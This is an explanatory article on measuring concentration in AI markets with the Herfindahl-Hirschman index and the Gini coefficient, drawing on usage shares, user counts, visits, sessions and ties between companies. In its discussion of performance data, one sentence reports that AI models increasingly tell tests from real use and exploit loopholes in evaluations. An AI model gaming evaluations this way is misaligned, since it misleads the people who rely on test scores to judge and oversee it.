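# Measuring AI market concentration from usage shares without performance data

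## What concentration in AI means and why usage data are used to measure it

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of the activity in a market. Economists measure it by combining firms' shares into one number. Studies of artificial intelligence (AI) often use two such measures. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all shares are equal, towards 1, when one firm holds everything. Complete sales figures for AI are hard to obtain, so analysts mostly compute these indices from usage shares, which are each supplier's share of a measure of use, such as users, website visits, downloads or spending.

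A usage share measures how much people use a system but not what the system can do. Some of the most capable AI models have few users because their developers restrict access. Whether a usage index can still describe how concentrated AI is depends first on which firms one means and how one defines "concentrated".

### From developer to user

An AI product usually involves three roles. The developer trains a model, the host runs it on its computers and answers requests, and the application is the product through which people use it. Cursor, a program for writing software, is an example from March 2026. Its coding model Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Cursor used Kimi through a host, Fireworks AI. Moonshot described the arrangement in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor had left Kimi out of its launch announcement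 and confirmed the link after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor also said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and its own training for the rest, which made Cursor partly a developer too.

Such overlaps are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory that also supplies models and operates a chatbot. Companies' roles also change quickly. In April 2026 the rocket company SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, which has been training new models from scratch and may soon stop relying on Moonshot's, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported. By December, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build, according to DevOps.com.

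Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it, because its developer, Moonshot, published its weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training). A closed-weight model is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, even though Amazon also hosts them. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reported that Amazon will now also run them on equipment it installs and operates in customers' own data centres. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), the best-performing American models are all closed, though the gap between them and open-weight models has been narrowing.

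*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. This matters for measurement because any number of hosts may serve the model without the developer seeing how much it is used.

Hosts usually meter and bill model use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026). Fireworks charges a flat rate per million tokens and processes more than 30 trillion tokens a day.

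### Four things that go by the name of concentration

Concentration in AI most often means that a few suppliers account for most of the AI in use. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. (An AI agent is a tool that plans and carries out several tasks with some autonomy.) The authority added in its press release that many firms develop such agents, but a handful have the vast majority of users.

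Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used provider shares for July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. The largest provider held 19%, and the HHI was about 1,150. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives an HHI of 2,086 for the first quarter of the same year, with OpenAI alone at 34%. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the two figures put what looks like the same market on opposite sides of that threshold. (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* labels its own figure "moderately concentrated", which fits the threshold of 2,500 that the agencies abandoned in 2023.) Akimitsu cautions that OpenRouter is a single platform, not a census of AI use.

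Concentration can also mean that few developers can build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give economic reasons to expect this. A frontier model needs vast computing power, data and scarce talent. Much of that cost comes before the first sale and does not grow with the number of customers, so it is lower per customer for a large seller than for a small one.

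Counts of developers suggest the opposite. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. But the brief counted firms that offer a model, and the count doesn't show how many of the 47 could build a frontier one. Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, roughly what twenty developers with equal shares would produce. That index is based on the number of models each developer released, 164 in total that year, so a minor laboratory's only release counts as much as the year's strongest model. The result also depends on whether models are grouped by developer or by country. When Akimitsu groups them by country, the index for the first seven months of 2026 exceeds 5,500 because nearly all the models came from the United States and China, though it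 is based on only 23 models.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost, or its quality below the competitive level, without losing too many customers. Concentration is at most a hint of it. Akimitsu's review of the economics cites Carl Shapiro's 2019 argument that higher concentration can just as easily reflect efficient firms winning customers as weaker competition, so one has to ask why it rose in each market. In the same year, Berry and colleagues warned against inferring market power directly from concentration, an inference that Akimitsu calls discredited.

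In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra observed, OpenAI had a significant lead in users and revenue, but there was little sign that this gave it power over price. When people compared answers without regard to market position, its best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra liken this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price falls to cost.

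Conversely, a firm might keep its customers even in a market with many good models if it has advantages such as default settings and privileged integration. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) lists both among the ways dominant digital services can strengthen their position. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, found in a draft report that competition in developing models was still active while a few firms controlled infrastructure and distribution channels.

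Finally, people call AI concentrated when many users depend on one system, whoever sells it to them, and the concern here is failure. Cen and colleagues argue that where a few organisations control the flow of models, computing or data, a local shock can spread to everyone downstream. Akimitsu adds that the danger for the physical inputs to AI chips is that supply stops altogether, since several of these inputs make up so little of the final cost that a price rise would not matter much.

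Supplier shares can hide this kind of dependence. In November 2026, the hosting company Baseten began offering DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models to Microsoft's cloud customers, with a single bill from Microsoft. A company that used all three models to spread its risk would still depend on one host. Before Cursor's users found the references to Kimi, a customer of both Cursor and Moonshot could not have known that the two products used the same underlying model.

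Cen and colleagues try to map such ties directly. They extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and computed the HHI and the Gini coefficient from the number of relationships each company has. For AI models, the Gini coefficient is 0.873, which is very unequal. The HHI is only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares, although the data include 1,204 companies. These shares are based on the number of documented ties, so a small trial can count as much as a huge contract. Cen and colleagues say that weighting the companies by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

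### Who wants the number

Competition authorities have the most settled use for concentration measures. In the United States, they use the HHI to help decide which mergers to scrutinize. The French authority used its 84% figure more loosely, to identify the main operators in a sector it was studying. BTW Media reports that the figure rests on data from Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, and that the opinion is advisory, with no remedy or finding of infringement. Usage figures can also have legal effects without anyone computing a share. In August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under stricter duties because it reaches at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) reported. That test counts only ChatGPT's own users, so the result does not depend on how many people use its rivals.

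AI governance researchers also worry about the power that concentration could bring. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI comes to perform most cognitive work, concentration in its supply could lead to a build-up of political and social power, and that competition policy would then help check that power as well as prices. For these researchers, it matters how many organisations can build the strongest systems, because that number affects how many firms a safety rule has to cover and how much it would matter if one of them ignored it.

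A hospital or bank that builds its work around one model has to decide whether to pay for a second, and work out whether the second would keep running if the first went down. A market-wide index helps little with this, because a supplier with 5% of the market can be a single point of failure for a customer that uses nothing else. The buyer needs to trace its own chain from application to host to developer.

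So an index of usage shares directly measures only the first of the four conditions, that few suppliers provide the AI in use. Applying it to frontier development, market power or dependence requires a further assumption.

### Why analysts turn to usage

Usage is a practical measure because outsiders can estimate some of it without the developers' help. Audience-measurement firms track what people do on their computers and phones, routing services such as OpenRouter record their own traffic, and the sites that distribute open-weight models count downloads. The resulting figures look like market shares and are published often. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the world's prompts to AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30% and Claude from 2% to 11%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT traci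 rynek. Ci konkurenci AI mocno rosną w siłę* (2026).

The available usage data are not good. The OECD brief describes even market-share data as "difficult to obtain". *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) explains that people reach models in so many ways that figures covering the whole market in comparable units hardly exist, and that turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic do not convert into one another. Some use also leaves little trace that outsiders can measure. For example, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*, Apple's new Siri answers as many requests as it can on the phone itself, with models that Apple built in collaboration with Google's Gemini models. Data on open-weight models are even worse. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that few sources on their use exist and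 few of those are reliable, partly because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody meaningfully uses.

Performance data, meaning evidence of what models can do and how well, exist for many public models, and the OECD builds indicators of performance and price from them. But these data have gaps that analysts cannot close, however careful they are.

Some models never receive a public score because the companies that adapt them to private data have no reason to publish the results. A test of the original model provides little evidence about a version that has had as much further training as Composer 2. Scores also go out of date. The OECD counted 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024, and found that models stay among the best for their price for only a few months. Fireworks co-founder Lin Qiao told Observer that the company's customers may retune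 their models once a week, once a day or even every few hours.

Even recent scores may not be comparable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at hard tasks but failing at some that seem simpler. The order of two models can therefore depend on which tasks the tester picks. The report also says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Scores obtained in that way are a poor guide to what a buyer will get.

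Unreleased models are the hardest to measure. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons, so outsiders could not test them. A developer may also keep a model entirely to itself and publish nothing about it, which leaves no score and no outside use to count.

The question is therefore whether usage shares, without performance data, can measure concentration in deployment (how few suppliers provide the AI that people and firms use) and in development (how few organisations can build frontier models, released or not). These can differ completely, because a laboratory that had the strongest model in the world but let nobody else use it would have a usage share of zero from that model.

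## How the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Gini coefficient work

A concentration index is calculated only from firms' shares. The arithmetic is the same whether the shares are of revenue, users or tokens, and however well the firms' models perform. Indices differ in how much weight they give to large firms and in whether the number of firms listed affects the result. The HHI and the Gini coefficient differ in both ways, so one can rise while the other falls.

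### Fewness and inequality in one number

The simplest index is the concentration ratio, which adds up the shares of the k largest firms:

CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ is the largest firm's share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. If three AI suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of usage, CR₁ is 60% and CR₂ is 90%. The French competition authority's 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is also a concentration ratio. An analyst needs only the leaders' shares to compute one, but has to choose k. The result does not depend on how the leaders divide their total, so a market split 45%, 45% and 10% also has a CR₂ of 90%. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, compared the four-firm ratio with the HHI on a selection of datasets and found that the two can rank markets differently.

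The HHI uses every firm's share and squares it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where n is the number of firms. For 60, 30 and 10 this gives 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600, or 0.46 if the shares are fractions. Squaring amounts to weighting each share by itself. The leader, with 60% of usage, contributes 78% of the index, while a firm with 1% of usage adds a single point. The fraction also has a direct meaning. If someone picks two tokens at random from everything the market produced, the chance that both came from the same supplier is 46%.

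The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the first version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 1945, in a book on foreign trade. He took the square root of the sum of squared market shares. Orris Herfindahl proposed the index without the root in 1950, in a doctoral dissertation on the American steel industry. Taking the root changes the values (0.46 becomes 0.68) but never changes which of two markets ranks as more concentrated. As Akimitsu recounts, Hirschman stated on record in 1964 that he had introduced the index first, and it now carries both names.

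In 1969 Morris Adelman proposed making HHI values easier to compare by converting them to an effective number of firms, which is the number of equal firms that would produce the same HHI. A market of n equal firms has an HHI of n × (1/n)², or 1/n, so the effective number is 1 divided by the HHI when shares are written as fractions. For the three suppliers, it is 1/0.46, or about 2.17.

The squares are a convention. In a 1977 book, Leslie Hannah and John Kay described a whole family of indices that raise the shares to some other power α. The formula for the effective number, which du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, reproduces, becomes

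effective number = (s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α)^(1/(1 − α))

A higher α puts more weight on the largest suppliers. The same three suppliers count as 2.29 equal firms when α is 1.5, as 2.17 when it is 2 (the HHI) and as 2.02 when it is 3. The differences are small here, but they become large when a market has a few big firms and a thousand small ones.

Bikker and Haaf (2002), in *Measures of Competition and Concentration in the Banking Industry*, report general agreement that concentration has two ingredients: how few firms there are and how unequal they are. A formula that they credit to P. E. Hart separates the two inside the HHI:

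HHI = (1 + CV²) / n

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean. The mean share is 1/n, and the squared differences between each share and the mean add up to the HHI minus 1/n. This sum also equals n times the variance, and the variance is CV²/n² by the definition of CV. So the HHI exceeds 1/n by exactly CV²/n.

For the three suppliers, the squared coefficient of variation of usage shares (CV²) is 0.38, so the HHI is (1 + 0.38)/3, or 0.46. If their shares were equal, the HHI would be 0.33, so inequality accounts for the remaining 0.13. Bikker and Haaf point out that very different markets can have the same HHI. For example, a market with one supplier at 68% of usage and many tiny rivals also has an HHI of about 0.46.

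### Inequality alone

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of incomes. To apply it to firms, an analyst ranks them from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative share of usage against the cumulative share of firms. If all firms are equal, the plot is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two as a fraction of the triangle under the diagonal. With the shares ranked from largest to smallest, the formula in du Pisanie amounts to

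Gini = 1 − (1·s₁ + 3·s₂ + 5·s₃ + … + (2n − 1)·sₙ) / n

For shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.0, and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2.0/3, or 0.33. The table shows how both indices move as the market changes.

| Market | HHI | Effective number of firms | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus seven firms with no usage | 4,600 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
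| 60, 40 (the 30 and the 10 have merged) | 5,200 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Adding seven firms with no usage does not change the HHI, because the square of zero is zero. It also leaves the bracket in the Gini formula unchanged, but it raises n from 3 to 10, so the Gini coefficient becomes 1 − 2.0/10 = 0.80. If the analyst listed all 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026, and the same three had all the usage, the coefficient would be 0.96. The Gini coefficient therefore depends heavily on which firms the analyst lists. This problem is acute with download data from a repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can add a model.

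The merger raises the HHI and lowers the Gini coefficient. When firms with shares a and b combine, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the HHI, an increase of 2ab, which here is 600 points. The Gini coefficient falls because the two remaining firms are closer in size than the three were. In the formula with CV, the drop in inequality lowers CV² from 0.38 to 0.04, but n also falls from 3 to 2, so the HHI rises from 1.38/3 to 1.04/2.

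A single monopolist has a Gini coefficient of 0 because there are no other firms to compare it with. The coefficient approaches 1 only when one firm has nearly the whole market and a great many others have almost none of it. Du Pisanie notes that some textbooks nevertheless say the coefficient reaches its maximum under monopoly.

### What economists ask of a concentration index

These results suggest that the Gini coefficient measures something other than concentration. Economists have tried to make such judgements rigorous by first deciding how a concentration index should behave. Hall and Tideman (1967), in *Measures of Concentration*, listed properties that they argued every concentration measure should have. The HHI satisfied them but the concentration ratio did not, although in practice its estimates were close to the HHI's. Encaoua and Jacquemin (1980), in *Degree of Monopoly, Indices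 of Concentration and Threat of Entry*, started from the theory of monopoly and looked for indices whose properties suit an industry-wide measure of monopoly power.

Hannah and Kay list seven criteria for a concentration index. *Industry Concentration & the Hannah-Kay Axioms*, a teaching exercise from Economics Network, treats four of them as the most important. An index should rise when sales move from a smaller firm to a larger one or when firms merge, and fall when a firm of below-average size enters. If one market has a higher k-firm concentration ratio than another for every k, it should also have the higher index.

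The HHI meets all four. The Gini coefficient meets the criterion about moving sales as long as the number of firms stays fixed, but it fails the others:

- **Entry.** A fourth supplier enters the example market and takes a tenth of each incumbent's usage, which leaves shares of 54, 27, 10 and 9. The HHI falls from 4,600 to 3,826, as it should, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.38.
- **Merger.** The Gini coefficient falls if the 10% supplier merges with either of the others. If the two largest merge, it rises to 0.40. An analyst therefore cannot correct the index by simply reading it backwards.
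- **Ranking.** Du Pisanie compares a market split 95 and 5 with one split 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The two-firm market is plainly the more concentrated, and its HHI is 9,050 against 6,500. Its Gini coefficient is the lower of the two, at 0.45 against 0.60.

Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, adds requirements that matter for messy data. A firm with a zero share should not affect the index, and a small change in the shares should change the index only slightly. The Gini coefficient meets neither requirement. In the example market, a newcomer with one ten-thousandth of usage would raise it from 0.33 to about 0.50.

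Hall and Tideman also wanted an index to halve if every firm split into two equal parts. If firms with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent split this way, the HHI falls from 4,600 to 2,300. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.33, although there are now twice as many competitors. Kvålseth thinks this property has no solid justification, because no real industry ever splits that way. That is true, but without the property we couldn't say that a market with an HHI of 2,300 is half as concentrated as one with an HHI of 4,600.

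Kvålseth argues that when market shares lie exactly halfway between equality and monopoly, a concentration index should lie halfway between its extremes. For ten firms, one with 55% and nine with 5% each, the HHI should then be 0.55, but it is about 0.33. The Gini coefficient passes this test. Because the HHI squares shares, it responds less to the same shift in usage in fragmented markets than in concentrated ones. If five points of usage move from the smallest firm to the largest, a market split 30, 30, 20 and 20 gains 150 points of HHI, while one split 70, 15, 10 and 5 gains 700. This is a good reason not to read equal changes in the HHI as equal changes in concentration. It is a weaker reason to abandon the index, because the HHI still moves in the right direction and the effective number of firms offers a more intuitive scale.

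The choice of index has changed conclusions about concentration before. Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient in 1989 and found that concentration in South African manufacturing had tended to increase between 1972 and 1982. Leach reworked the figures in 1992, for 1972 to 1985, with an index that accounts for the number of firms, and found a downward trend. Du Pisanie, who describes both studies, thinks that studies based on the Gini coefficient should be disregarded or redone. Adelman had explained in 1951 why it is a mistake to draw conclusions about concentration from measures of inequality, and Hannah and Kay complained in 1977 that economists were still doing so.

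A published Gini coefficient can be made usable by subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by the number of firms. This gives another effective number of firms, which corresponds to an index by Hall and Tideman. In the example market it is 2.0 (3 × 0.67). It stays at 2.0 when the seven unused firms join the list (10 × 0.20) and falls to 1.8 after the merger (2 × 0.90), as it should. This index gives more weight to small firms than the HHI does.

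Hannah and Kay's criteria also require that random growth raise measured concentration. The Economics Network exercise starts with eight equal firms. In each period, half of the firms double their sales and the other half halve theirs. The HHI rises from 1,250 to about 3,140 after three periods, even though no firm was better than another. A rise in the HHI of usage is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the leading model has improved relative to its rivals.

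### When only the largest shares are known

Usage data rarely cover every supplier. A typical source names the leaders and groups the rest as "other", which leaves the HHI uncertain. It can still be bounded without assuming anything about who the others are.

Suppose the m largest shares are known and the remaining firms have a combined share R. The HHI is lowest if R is spread over so many tiny firms that their squares come to almost nothing:

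lower bound = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²

For the upper bound, recall that moving usage from a smaller firm to a larger one always raises the HHI. The index is therefore highest when the hidden firms are as large as they can be. None of them can be larger than sₘ, or it would be among the named leaders. So the worst case has as many hidden firms of size sₘ as fit into R, plus one firm with whatever is left:

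upper bound = lower bound + q·sₘ² + r²

where q is the number of times sₘ fits into R and r is the leftover. If an analyst knows only that the leader in the example market has 60%, the other 40% could belong to one firm or to thousands, and the HHI is between 3,600 and 5,200. Once the 30% supplier is known as well, the range shrinks to 4,500–4,600. Naldi and Flamini's *Interval estimation of the herfindahl-hirschman index under incomplete market information* (2014) likewise gives two rigorous bounds for a market in which only the largest shares are known. Others prefer a single estimate: Nauenberg, Basu and Chand (1997), in *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information*, used combinatorics to estimate how much the unattributed part of a market adds to the index.

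The largest share, s₁, is enough to set rougher bounds on the HHI. With shares written as fractions, the HHI is at least s₁², which is one of the squares in the sum. It is at most s₁, because replacing one factor in each square with s₁ cannot lower the total, and the new total is s₁ since the shares add up to 1.

If the source gives only a combined share, the range of possible HHI values is wide. This example assumes that the French authority's figure for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is exactly 84%, and that they are the three largest suppliers. The HHI would be at least 2,352 if each had 28%, and could approach 7,056 if one had nearly all of the 84%.

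Akimitsu deliberately reports lower bounds. When a source pools small suppliers, Akimitsu includes them in the total, which lowers every other supplier's share, but does not square the pooled share. When the listed quantities add up to more than the published total, Akimitsu uses their sum as the denominator, which also lowers the shares. When a source revises its figures, Akimitsu uses the latest edition and describes this rule as conservative too. The rule is good practice, but it isn't conservative, because a revision can raise or lower the index.

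Akimitsu's HHI of 1,149 for OpenRouter may be too low, but the pooled suppliers could not raise it above the United States agencies' threshold of 1,800. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. Even if providers with just under 16% each held the remaining 81%, the HHI would stay below about 1,660. This bound accounts only for missing firms, not for errors in the reported shares or differences between the platform's users and everyone else.

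### Ties between AI companies

The network study by Cen and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how much the two indices can differ on the same data. The data are ties between organisations, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of models. The researchers began with 36 developers of large models, from OpenAI and Google to small firms such as Numenta, and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022. A language model then read the pages and extracted pairs of organisations, with the type and direction of each tie. In a manual check of 50 extracted ties, 45 were right in every field examined, one had the wrong status, and the researchers could no longer check the sources for the other four.

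Cen and colleagues merged all reports of the same tie within a month to avoid counting press coverage. The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership appeared in 35 documents in April 2026 but counts only once for that month. It counts again in any other month when a document mentions it, so publicity still has some effect on the count. For the concentration measures, they kept only established ties between companies and left out disputes, competition and regulation. A company's share is its portion of these ties.

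| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI (0 to 1) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods, services or access | 1,705 | 0.831 | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 27.6 |

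The Gini coefficients are all close to the top of their range and the HHIs are all close to the bottom. Both are correct. If the 1,204 companies with ties about AI models had equal shares, the HHI would be 1/1,204, or 0.0008. The actual HHI is 0.036, about 44 times as high. This is extreme inequality, which the Gini coefficient reflects, but the HHI is still low because the equal-share value is so small. By the rule for the largest share, an HHI of 0.036 means that no company can have more than 19% of the ties.

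*The Measurement of Inequality, Concentration, and Diversification* gives a formula in which inequality equals concentration multiplied by the number of units. With thousands of companies on the list, modest concentration therefore means very high inequality.

The two indices rank the parts of the network differently by concentration. The data ties have a lower Gini coefficient than the investment ties but more than twice the HHI. For AI models, converting the Gini coefficient with Hall and Tideman's index gives about 153 effective companies, while the HHI gives 27.6. The many minor companies count for much more in the first number.

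Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising. They report that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% of companies and the effective number all trended roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026. But a rising effective number means a falling HHI, so by that index the network became less concentrated. This is the pattern to expect when many small companies join a network, and the number of companies did grow throughout the period. The top 10% also grows with the number of companies, and has about 368 members when there are 3,677. The evidence for rising inequality between companies is therefore stronger than the evidence for rising concentration.

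A low HHI in these data also does not show that the supply of AI models is open. Counting ties instead of revenue probably lowers the index, as Cen and colleagues warn, and several other features of the method also lower it. Each tie counts toward the shares of both companies, so a company that was party to every tie in the network would still have a share of only one half. Buyers therefore have shares too. IBM rents models from OpenAI, for example, and that tie adds as much to IBM's share as to OpenAI's, though only the seller's side would count toward a market share. The search also capped the results at the same number for each of the 36 starting developers, which limited how many more ties it could find for the busiest than for the most obscure.

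## Users, visits, tokens and spending as measures of usage

An index of AI usage concentration depends on what is counted as usage. The web-analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received 56.4% of the world's web visits to AI assistants in September 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite also used Similarweb's data but added mobile app sessions, and put ChatGPT's share at 81.4% for July to September, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). The HHI is about 3,920 for web visits alone and about 6,720 for visits and app sessions together, equivalent to markets of about 2.5 and 1.5 equal-sized firms.

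### Active users

An active user is someone who opens a service at least once in a given period, usually a month. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users across 25 national markets in May 2026, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives their shares as 46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%. Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot had between 1.6% and 3.3% each. These shares give an HHI of 3,064, and the missing 2.2% could add at most 3 points.

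User counts favour services that people come across without looking. Someone who tries Gemini once on a new Android phone counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. Sensor Tower's Seema Shah said in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* that about 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's. But Shah added that Gemini is also among the leading assistants on iPhones, where Google has no such advantage.

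Shares also depend on the period over which users are counted. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* found that ChatGPT's app had the highest proportion of monthly users who return on a given day, so a count of daily users would give it a larger share than a count of monthly users. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Self-reported figures like these can't be turned into shares because they use different definitions, as Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's report, points out.

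A further problem is multi-homing, the use of several competing services in the same period. Sensor Tower counts a person who uses one brand on a phone and a laptop only once, but it counts a person who uses several brands once for each brand. The published shares confirm this. Dividing ChatGPT's 1.11 billion users by its 46.4% share gives a total of 2.39 billion, and the figures for Gemini and Claude give almost the same total. This total is the sum of all the services' audiences, which is larger than the number of people who use AI, so the proportion of those people who use ChatGPT must be higher than 46.4%.

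The HHI can differ depending on whether shares are based on user counts or time spent. For example, of 100 people who use AI, 80 use service X and 40 use service Y, so 20 use both. The user counts add up to 120, which gives X a share of 66.7% and Y 33.3%, for an HHI of 5,556. If all 100 people spend the same amount of time on AI, and the 20 who use both spend 90% of theirs on X, then X has 78% of the time (60 + 18) and Y has 22%, for an HHI of 6,568. If those 20 people spent 90% of their time on Y instead, the HHI would be 5,288.

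The user counts are identical in both cases. They match the shares of time only if the 20 people who use both services spend two-thirds of their time on Y, the less popular one. Each person who uses both adds one user to X and one to Y, which pulls the two user shares closer together. In markets with a clear leader, user counts therefore tend to understate concentration unless people who use several services strongly prefer the smaller ones.

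Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that 65.8% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in May 2026, while 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude. Both percentages count the people who used both apps, so they imply that ChatGPT had about 18 times as many users as Claude. Apptopia also gives Claude roughly 17% of the consumer mobile market, which is impossible at that ratio. The figures must use different definitions, which Apptopia's brief doesn't explain.

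One way to avoid double counting is to measure time spent. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's research, gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the user counts for May gives ChatGPT 71% of the three services' combined time, compared with 55% of their combined users. The HHI for the three is about 5,570 when measured by time and about 4,250 when measured by users. This calculation is rough because the minutes may cover only people who use the apps. Measuring time also changes which services appear important. DeepSeek had only 3.2% of users in May, but according to Huang, it, ChatGPT and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter.

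### Visits and sessions

A web visit starts when someone opens a site and ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight, so it may contain one question or several hours of work. Counting visits instead of users gives more weight to people who return often, which favours ChatGPT. In Similarweb data reported by Momentic, ChatGPT's visitors came an average of 12.0 times in September, compared with 8.4 times for Gemini's and 8.5 for Claude's. The HHI for the same seven websites that month is 3,375 by unique visitors and about 4,060 by visits.

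Visits can also grow without any new users. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* reports that visits to AI platforms rose 70% in the year to May, while unique visitors rose 57%.

Web visits exclude mobile apps, AI features inside other products, and programs that call a model directly. Infobae notes that this undercounts Copilot, which people use inside Windows and Office; Claude, which many use through coding tools; and DeepSeek, whose open models run on other companies' computers. The undercount also varies between assistants with apps. By Momentic's figures for the United States in May, apps accounted for 60% of Perplexity's users, 38% of ChatGPT's and 24% of DeepSeek's. These figures don't account for people who use both the app and the site.

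App data can produce a different ranking from web visits. Fortune (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the app market in Apptopia's data, Gemini 25.2% and Grok 15.2%. Grok's share of web visits that month was only 3.4%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*.

Visit counts can also depend on which web addresses are included. Microsoft moved Copilot's website to a new address in September and October. Momentic calculated that visits to the old address fell by 52% in October, while combined visits to both addresses were flat.

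Graphite's estimate includes the missing apps by adding app sessions to web visits. However, an earlier edition of Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* explains that app sessions don't follow the 30-minute rule for web visits. Opening an app five times in half an hour could count as five sessions, while five looks at a website would count as one visit. Apps made up 83% of all use in that edition, so they largely determine the result. Graphite compared Similarweb's web estimates with records from eight sites and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide, but it had no app records to compare. Ethan Smith, who wrote the edition, runs Graphite, an agency that sells services for being found through search engines and AI. He discloses a financial interest in showing that AI use is large.

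Gemini's share in the newer estimate looks too low. Graphite counted 76 billion sessions across six assistants in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Gemini's 5% would be about 3.8 billion sessions, some 2.6 billion of them on its website. That leaves 1.2 billion sessions for the app's 950 million monthly users, or little more than one each per month, which is hard to reconcile with the 100 minutes per user that Huang reports. If Graphite is missing much of Gemini's use on phones, the HHI of 6,718 is too high.

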